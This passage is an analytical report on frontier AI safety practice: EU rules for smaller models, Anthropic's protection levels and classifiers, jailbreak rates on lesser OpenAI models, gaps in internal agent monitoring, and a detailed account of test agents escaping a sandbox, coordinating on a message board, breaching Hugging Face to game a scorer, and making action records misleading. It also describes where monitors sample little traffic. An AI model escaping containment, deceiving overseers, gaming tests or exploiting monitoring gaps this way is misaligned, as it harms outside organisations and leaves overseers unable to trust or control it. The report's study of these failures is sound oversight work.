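The company still has to assess the model, monitor it after release and report to the AI Office. The regulator therefore still gets most of the information it would otherwise receive, but the public and independent researchers get much less. If OpenAI released a model like GPT-4.1 today and it qualified by comparison with o3, the company could again publish no safety report at launch, but it would now have to send one to the AI Office. It would not have to put o3 through the Code's full assessment first, because o3 was already on the market when the Code was published.

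Under a separate security exemption in the Code, a developer does not have to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. As downloadable models improve, the exemption will cover a growing number of closed models, whether or not the downloadable ones are safe.

### A worked example

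Suppose a developer gives a large model the full assessment, finds its risks acceptable, and sends its Model Report to the AI Office in January. In April it distils that model into a small, cheap one. Campos used a similar case to explain the exemption, saying that a company that can show Claude Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, should have little extra to do for them.

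The large model qualifies as a reference because it has completed the process, its developer knows it well, and nothing has since cast doubt on the result. The developer then looks for new risk scenarios. It finds none for biological weapons, since a smaller copy of the same model is unlikely to give an attacker a new route. Cyberattacks need more thought because the small model costs so little to run that a criminal could use thousands of copies to probe different targets, and the Code lists scalability as a possible source of risk. The developer decides that the large model's assessment already covered attacks on this scale.

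The developer next compares the two models' benchmark scores. On biology, the small model scores 58%, well below the large model's 70%, so the developer keeps the exemption for biology. On a test of finding software flaws, the small model scores higher, 64% against 60% with a margin of error of one point, because the developer gave it extra training on code. The developer can still claim the exemption for cyberattacks if it can show that the four-point gain doesn't materially increase the risk. That would be hard to show with a lightweight test, especially given the safety margin, so the developer arranges for outside evaluators to test the small model's cyber abilities.

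A less capable model can still be more dangerous than a larger one if it has weaker safeguards. For example, the large model's risks might be acceptable only because a classifier blocks dangerous biology questions, and the developer might remove that classifier from the small model to save money. Anthropic made a choice of this general kind when it released Haiku 4.5 under a lower safety standard than Sonnet 4.5. Such a choice is compatible with the exemption only if the small model's lower capability offsets the risk added by its weaker safeguards.

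In June, outside researchers discover that the January tests badly underestimated the large model's knowledge of biology, and the large model loses its status as a safe reference. The developer now has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. The small model could therefore stay on sale until December without outside testing, even though the reason for skipping that testing no longer holds. That is a long time for a model that may have millions of users, though the developer must still act sooner if it finds that the model's own risks are unacceptable.

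The exemption applies only to the EU's rules. A developer still has to check its models against each of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

### Models that never leave the company

An unreleased research model drove the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it matters whether these rules apply before release. Parts of the Code clearly apply then. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include a developer's own use, and signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Signatories must also run lighter tests at chosen points during development, protect the weights of unreleased models, and keep track of serious incidents throughout a model's life. The test points might depend on the amount of training or the tools a model can access.

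But the firmest deadlines depend on release. A company must complete the full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and its Model Report is also due before release. A model that stays inside the company may never reach either deadline. Lighter tests can prompt a full assessment earlier, but the company chooses when to run them and how to respond to the results.

The Code covers unreleased versions of a model more clearly when that model is already on sale. It counts versions of the same model together when they contribute to its risks, including the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. The Model Report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It is less clear whether the upper tier's obligations cover a separate research model. The drafters say these obligations apply to providers of the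 most advanced models on the EU market, so a company could argue that they don't cover a model it never intends to sell.

Even where the Code applies, its security measures are poorly suited to stopping a model from attacking somebody else. Signatories must sandbox their models, but the stated purpose is to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. A sandbox could do that and still leave the model a route to another company's servers.

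## What protection does a released model get if it is rated low?

A released model still gets some protection if its developer rates it low. Anthropic's 2025 policy contains the fullest public description of this baseline, which the company called the ASL-2 Standard. The stricter ASL-3 Standard was for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The baseline, and what a higher rating added

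Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests, ran automated systems to detect misuse, and enforced a usage policy that banned the most harmful uses. When customers fine-tuned a model, the company normally filtered their data for harmful content and ran automated checks that the model's safety training still worked. It also let users report dangerous answers and paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. To protect the weights, Anthropic limited where staff could store copies, reviewed its suppliers' security, and based employees' access on their jobs.

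Anthropic could meet ASL-2 by doing the things on its list. To meet ASL-3, it had to show that its protections worked.

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim against misuse | Make misuse less common | Withstand persistent attempts at misuse |
| Main defences | Refusal training and automated detection | Several layers, each meant to catch what the others miss |
| Proof required | None specified beyond routine checks | Attacks by testers with realistic resources must fail to extract dangerous help consistently |
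| New jailbreaks | Reporting channels and a bounty | Evidence that the company finds and fixes them quickly enough |
| Thieves to keep out | Most opportunistic attackers | Most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies |
| Security staff | No figure | Roughly 5–10% of employees |

Even ASL-3 was not meant to stop a government that targeted Anthropic specifically. In May 2025 the company also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, from the threats ASL-3 had to stop. It argued that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. If so, protections against misuse matter more for preventing such a disaster than security for the weights.

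In October 2024 Anthropic also reduced the baseline by dropping its commitment to protect ASL-2 models from outsiders who might copy them through distillation. The company reasoned that models at this level were below a dangerous threshold, so copies would not be dangerous either. This makes sense if the rating is correct, but if Anthropic later found that it had underestimated a model, it could not recall the copies.

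Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic placed under ASL-3. According to Fortune (2025), all of Anthropic's earlier models had been under ASL-2.

### What became of the levels in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped defining levels for future models. It now uses the ASL names only for the protections it already has, because it found that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid".

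Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections must include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. If a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic will apply protections that are at least as strong to more uses. The policy no longer sets a threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI concluded that the rewritten policy did not lower any existing protection, but weakened the company's commitments to stronger ones in future.

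The rewrite changed more for models below the thresholds, because the policy no longer lists the baseline measures they must have. Instead, Anthropic must describe each public model's protections in its Risk Reports and either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Readers may learn more about a low-rated model's safeguards from these reports than from a general list, but Anthropic can now remove a baseline measure without first amending its policy.

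### How layered checks work, and why lesser models go without them

Much of the extra protection on a dangerous model comes from classifiers that check conversations as they happen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's original classifiers for weapons-related content added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. At that rate, a service handling ten million exchanges a day would refuse 38,000 of them, many of them probably from people with legitimate questions, such as biology students.

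The cost of a classifier is harder to justify for a small model. A classifier of a given size costs about the same to run whichever model it guards, so it raises the cost of a cheap model by a larger proportion. In one design, Cunningham and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, as the classifier. Using that design to guard Haiku 3.5 itself would mean running a second model of the same size over every exchange. A developer that thinks the small model knows too little to help someone make a weapon would be paying a lot to block answers that would do little harm.

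The researchers saved compute by running only a small classifier on most traffic. It checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger classifier that took roughly three times as much compute to run. A flag from the small classifier led to a second check, not a refusal, so it could flag some harmless exchanges without annoying users. If the small classifier used one unit of compute per exchange, 100 exchanges took 100 units for the small classifier and about 30 for the larger one, so the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total.

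To reduce this further, the team replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score for how harmful an exchange looks. The model already produces this activity when it writes its answer, so the probe takes almost no extra computation. According to an explainer from UNU, the United Nations University, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's.

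The final system cost about one-fortieth as much as running a large classifier on everything. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial in which the classifiers scored conversations without blocking them. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would get the second check and 50 would be refused, compared with 380 refusals under the original system. Few conversations would then need human review.

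These savings weaken the case for leaving small models without classifiers. Even if the second check cost as much as the small model's own answer, applying it to 5.5% of exchanges would add only about 5.5% to the cost. The developer would still have to train a probe for each model, since models differ internally, and would still risk some delays and wrongly refused requests.

Classifiers are not a complete defence. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts using automated tools and substantial effort had found some in an earlier two-stage version. The classifiers in these tests also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not have stopped fraud on any model. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in the system's success.

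A low-rated model can also help protect a more dangerous one. In the two-stage tests, the larger classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

### The models that take over

People can end up using a less protected model without choosing it. ChatGPT, for example, switched GPT-5 users to a mini version when they reached their usage limit, whatever they were discussing. The limit was ten messages every five hours for free users and 160 every three hours for Plus subscribers, according to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025).

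According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company filtered the training data for the whole GPT-5 family and trained every model to give "safe completions". Under this method, OpenAI judges whether the answer is safe as well as whether the user seems to mean harm, so a model can answer a biology question in general terms while leaving out dangerous detail. OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry, which activated further safeguards. This was a precaution, as the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

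In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-5-main, the fast model that handled most questions, was considerably easier to misuse than gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI considered more dangerous. When testers used known jailbreaks to ask about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. For questions about violence, the rates were 5.2% and 0.1%. These prompts were designed to defeat the safeguards, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower. The fast model did about as well as GPT-4o, which it replaced, so OpenAI had improved the stronger model's resistance without making the same progress on the faster one.

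A developer can also switch models to reduce risk. If Anthropic could not immediately give a model the ASL-3 protections it needed, its 2025 policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. One of these was "downgrading to a less-capable model in a particular domain". A user might talk to the strongest model about most subjects but get answers about dangerous biology from a weaker one. Such measures needed the same executive approval as a release.

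Downgrading protects against misuse by sending flagged requests to a weaker model that was rated low-threat, instead of refusing them. A student whose harmless question is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, so mistaken flags harm the service less than refusals would. Anthropic preferred measures that changed customers' experience as little as possible, provided they were safe enough.

But downgrading works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous knowledge. If the strong model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the weaker one refuses half, sending these requests to the weaker model raises the share that get an answer from 1% to 50%. Even if each of its answers is only a tenth as useful to an attacker as the strong model's, the attacker gets five times as much help, because for every 100 requests, 50 answers worth a tenth each replace one full answer. The developer therefore needs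 to test how much the weaker model knows and how well it refuses, or keep the stronger model's classifiers running after the switch.

### What NBC News found

In October 2025, NBC News published tests of a jailbreak on several OpenAI models. GPT-5 refused harmful requests in all 20 tests, but the safeguards failed in 49% of tests on GPT-5-mini, 93% on the older o4-mini, and 97.2% on two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

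These results are strong evidence that OpenAI's lesser models were less well protected than its flagship, at least against this jailbreak, but weaker evidence about why. The newer mini model may have done better than o4-mini because safety training had improved, though the models also differed in other ways. NBC News found that the latest major versions of Anthropic's, Google's, Meta's and xAI's models refused its questions about weapons. It did not show whether those companies' small and older models would have refused too.

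OpenAI told NBC News that requests for help with mass harm broke its usage policies and that it might ban users who made them repeatedly. It also said it constantly refined its models and invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. NBC News reported its findings to OpenAI after one such invitation in August, but the jailbreak still appeared to work on several of the models when the story was published. OpenAI had said o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before its release that April. Even a model that had received serious safety attention at launch could be highly vulnerable six months later, while people were still using it in ChatGPT.

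The danger depends on the quality of the answers as well as how often the models gave them. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. She found that many individual steps appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. In a study Anthropic commissioned in spring 2025, people without relevant experience had two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 did better than those with only the internet, but neither group produced a plan that would clearly cause mass casualties. If the model that first needed ASL-3 gave only this much help, a less capable one would probably give less. This supports lighter protection for weaker models, but it does not justify a failure rate above 90%.

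Downloadable models need different protection, because users can run them without the developer's classifiers and retrain them to refuse less. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed harmful material from the training data, with a focus on hazardous knowledge about biology. This protection remains after download, although a determined user could try to teach the model what is missing.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, describes July reports that chatbots including ChatGPT were still giving detailed, accurate instructions for biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not notify the authorities. The summary does not name the models behind ChatGPT's answers, so it does not show whether OpenAI had closed the gap between its flagship and lesser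 models.

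## Which internal uses are monitored, and which were left out?

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments, and train and test newer models. They often use their strongest systems for this work, including some they never plan to release. Before summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic monitored their staff's everyday coding agents much more closely than the models in training runs and tests.

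Coding agents were a sensible place to start monitoring, because an agent that writes a developer's code could add security holes, undermine safety research or corrupt the training data of later models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines each of these dangers for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff already used the model heavily for research, training and security work, sometimes with little human involvement. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not always reliably.

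### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's internal coding agents could use some company systems and read the code and documentation behind the company's safeguards. In some cases they could also try to change those safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI described its system for monitoring the agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains how the system worked.

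After each session, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full conversation, including user and developer instructions, the agent's answers and chain of thought, and every tool it had used, with the results. The monitor looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intentions or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigned any problem a category and a severity level and alerted staff. People saw only the conversations that looked problematic, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

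This monitoring happened after the fact, but half an hour is soon enough to investigate while the records are fresh and perhaps to reverse any damage. OpenAI hoped faster reviews would eventually let it check actions before agents took them.

The system monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate internal tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious problems, such as a model coherently scheming against its developer.

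These figures are encouraging about the worst behaviour, but they include only what the monitor detected. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in ordinary use. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not reported. That is a fairly easy test, because employees report only the problems they notice.

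Monitoring also found that one agent, after receiving an "Access is denied" error, repeatedly tried to get around the restriction before returning to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

Less than 0.1% of the internal coding traffic remained outside the monitoring system, mainly because some staff used custom or local setups. If the same share applied to sessions, fewer than 20,000 out of 20 million would have gone unmonitored. These sessions might differ from the rest, since a custom setup may give an agent unusual tools or permissions. OpenAI said it was working to cover the remaining traffic.

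### What the 99.9% did not include

OpenAI was monitoring more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach revealed a much larger gap. OpenAI wrote that its chain-of-thought monitoring had historically focused on internal coding with frontier models "rather than research workloads", which include the runs in which the company trains and tests its models.

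Both statements can be true because the 99.9% was a share of coding traffic only. Suppose a company has 1,000 coding sessions and 9,000 training and test runs in a day. If it monitors 999 of the coding sessions and none of the other runs, it covers 99.9% of coding but only about 10% of its total activity. Monitoring the remaining coding session would add one session to that total, while monitoring 1% of the training and test runs would add 90 runs.

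OpenAI's monitoring had also covered some long-running sessions. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes the company on the "limited, monitored internal use" of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. During that use, staff observed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI also had security tools that watched its research network for suspicious activity, but a network alert reveals much less about what an agent is trying to do than its chain of thought does.

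But the chain-of-thought monitor that OpenAI later deployed was not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the July breach. OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity on its released models, because it wanted to measure everything the tested models could do. It therefore relied heavily on the sandbox to contain an unreleased research model, which it monitored less closely than an ordinary coding assistant.

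The priority still made some sense, because a coding agent had legitimate access to company systems, whereas OpenAI intended a test agent to stay in its sandbox. Training also happens at a very large scale, so monitoring all of it would add considerably to computing costs. But without routinely reviewing what the agents did, OpenAI had less evidence about whether the isolation worked.

After the breach, OpenAI searched the chains of thought it had saved from earlier training and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not meant to use. It has since begun extending the monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

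### How Anthropic sampled its internal traffic

Anthropic's monitoring also started with coding. The relevant section of its February 2026 Risk Report is titled "Internal automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code use"; Claude Code is the company's coding agent. By April, Anthropic was also sampling other internal traffic, though at much lower rates.

Anthropic had two automated monitors, both using Claude Opus 4.6. One read the model's response and reasoning without the prompt. The other also read the prompt, which can contain much of the earlier work in a long agent session, so it had more context but also more text to process.

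The table shows how much traffic each monitor read from most internal users in April 2026. An agent scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

| Internal traffic | Monitor reading the response only | Monitor reading the prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent scaffolds | All responses with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the model used a tool to take an action |
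| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of responses with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| Traffic of every kind | No general sample | A further 0.02% |
| Reinforcement learning and most evaluations | Not covered | Not covered |

The second monitor also checked everything that the first had flagged. Even without those checks, if a 25% sample gives each action an independent one-in-four chance of selection, the monitor will check at least one action in 94% of ten-action sessions. Each check can also include what the agent did earlier. Anthropic therefore estimated that the monitor covered most prompts from the common scaffolds. At the 0.2% rate, the monitor would check at least one action in only about 2% of ten-action sessions.

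People reviewed only a small fraction of what the monitors flagged. The second monitor flagged about 1% of the ordinary traffic it read, and a further automated stage discarded about 95% of those flags, which would leave roughly 50 out of 100,000 exchanges. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 sessions a week. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months average about 46 a week, so the two companies may have asked people to examine similar numbers of serious cases, although they defined those cases differently.

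Anthropic also used a threat rating to choose which flags people should see. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs running on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the next stage did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thought this was probably because that stage focused on the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotaging safety research. Accidental deletion was a lower priority, even though it clearly went against what the user wanted.

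In the April update, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. Its August Risk Report gave the same sampling rates, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity implications. The company had upgraded the second monitor to Claude Opus 4.8, which may have improved each check without increasing the number of checks. About half of the text from the agent scaffolds passed through that monitor. The 0.02% sample of remaining traffic was inconsistent. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that after-the-fact monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use.

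### Training and tests at Anthropic

Anthropic had a separate system for reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Before a run, the company checked the tasks for flaws that might reward cheating. During the run, it used automated monitors to detect bad behaviour, and researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random. Anthropic found and fixed many problems this way, but it also found that some faulty tasks had got through. It warned that the training monitors might miss rare but serious bad behaviour.

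Evaluations were monitored less. According to the April update, the two internal monitors did not cover most of them, although Anthropic kept records of most runs for later investigation. By contrast, in the account on ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led to the August report's higher risk rating occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. On either account, the monitors checked very little of this activity at the time.

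Anthropic did not start reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations until 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. It found incidents dating back to April, and could have discovered the earliest about three months sooner if it had reviewed the transcripts as the runs finished. The models in those evaluations had received their usual safety training, but Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that it normally uses to prevent misuse.

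### Staff and contractors outside the system

Some internal use left no adequate record. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start several helper agents with their permission checks turned off. The company found out because one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs.

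Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but without a record it cannot confirm this or rule out something worse. The lack of a record also delayed the discovery. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but as of the August report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

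A much larger gap involved contractors who provide human feedback for Anthropic's training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. About 50,000 people had access during that time, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from logging what the filters would have flagged, so suspicious exchanges never reached reviewers.

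Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argued that someone would need sustained help over weeks to make meaningful progress towards a biological weapon. But the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, which could be enough for sustained help, so the small number of flagged transcripts is more reassuring than that argument. How reassuring it is depends on how many transcripts Anthropic had kept and how well the search worked.

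### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, gives the results of a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covering 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR confidential information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

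METR assessed whole companies instead of single model releases. It investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined whether the agents had the necessary abilities, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were good at software projects whose results were easy to check, but considerably weaker at strategy and stealth.

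METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority when they struggled with a difficult task, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. OpenAI similarly found that its coding agents were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a job. Such behaviour can occur whenever a task is hard, including during a training run or a test, so developers have reason to monitor more than everyday coding.

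METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but were of "variable quality". Neither that report nor the assessment's executive summary estimates how much agent activity went unreviewed. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its overall findings don't reliably show which had the largest gaps.

The companies also had considerable influence over what the public could learn. METR let them remove or anonymise their confidential information, and it disclosed those redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another developer started the process and withdrew.

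METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR said it knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The report is therefore stronger evidence for the problems it describes than for the absence of others.

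The assessment also came before the most serious known failures in research settings. METR expected agents to be capable of more robust rogue deployments within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. METR's *Featured Research* page lists no second Frontier Risk Report among its risk assessments. The newest one listed is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach from 26 August.

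## What happened when test environments were assumed to be safe?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies ran the tests because they expected the models to be good at hacking and wanted to measure how good. They trusted the test environment because it was supposed to be closed, leaving the models no real systems to attack.

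The companies' reports show what staff noticed and decided at each point. In both cases, evidence that the environment was not closed existed for weeks or months before anyone acted on it.

### Why OpenAI's usual safeguards were off

One of OpenAI's cyber tests is ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers it uses on its public products, which would have blocked the kind of hacking the test requires.

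The agents also ran without protections that OpenAI could have kept without spoiling the test. OpenAI's coding product comes with instructions that encourage an agent to stay within bounds, and customers can have a second model review risky actions before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the product's instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. A developer can let an agent attack its assigned target and still stop it from attacking anything else. OpenAI turned off the classifiers to get an accurate measurement, but that does not explain why it had so little live supervision.

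OpenAI relied on the sandbox instead. The agents had no direct internet connection, so OpenAI let them get the software packages they needed from an internal server. Many of them shared the same login details for it. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. It apparently did not anticipate that agents would search the package server for weaknesses or use it to contact each other.

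The choice of model and tasks made trouble more likely. Most of the agents in the breach ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests. Agents with an impossible task kept looking for other ways to succeed. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

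### What OpenAI's staff noticed and decided

The problem began during training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a task that depended on files the agent could not access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

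The table follows OpenAI's account of the next eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports no halt to the runs |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects suspicious activity on the research network, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
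| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity makes the package server fail, and responders find that an intruder has gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the server, removes the shared login details from new runs and blocks the flaws it has found |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server is in service | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None; OpenAI does not yet know |
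| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None; OpenAI does not yet know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff start stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Login details that OpenAI finds match ones Hugging Face has already replaced | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |

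OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. The responders knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. In most workplaces that would look like a break-in, but staff expect hacking during a hacking test, so the activity may have seemed normal.

The discovery of 5 July was harder to dismiss, because somebody had taken control of a server that agents were only supposed to download from. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found but did not change the models, the impossible tasks or the lack of live monitoring, so the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but an agent succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

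The people who allowed the restart may not have known how much had happened. OpenAI writes that neither the message board's existence nor the importance of the agents' communication was apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for handling incidents. Yet on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before that.

The delay also affected the research model. Part of its training took place while agents had access to the message board and the internet, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools they were not meant to have. If OpenAI had stopped the runs in May, the model might have had less chance to learn this behaviour.

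During the breach, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found out only because agents had also attacked OpenAI's systems. The alert on 19 July concerned those internal attacks, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until the next day. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

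The agents had time to do further harm even after a correct alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including login details for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool. According to OpenAI's timeline, this happened between the alert and the first shutdowns.

OpenAI estimates that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, early enough to stop the runs and prevent the break-in. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company improved its monitoring after learning what this attack looked like. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff had investigated one and let the test continue. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026)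 concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, for about 5%.

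A risk assessment of one agent in one sandbox would have missed much of this danger. The agents divided up work, shared what they learned, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results alone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task.

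OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test, but the investigators give a different motive. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up the board. However, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected.

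This motive is more worrying for anyone who relies on records to supervise agents. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, an agent made the record of an action misleading. The examples the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the misleading transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use different records.

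The investigators could not examine why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue. Their agreement with the company covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's investigation and planned reforms. The account of what staff knew in May, June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

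The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, depended on the company for data, and could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Three people could not read all the material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad counts of agents and messages deserve more confidence than Sol's interpretation of the agents' reasoning because they are easier to check.

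### Anthropic's search through its own tests

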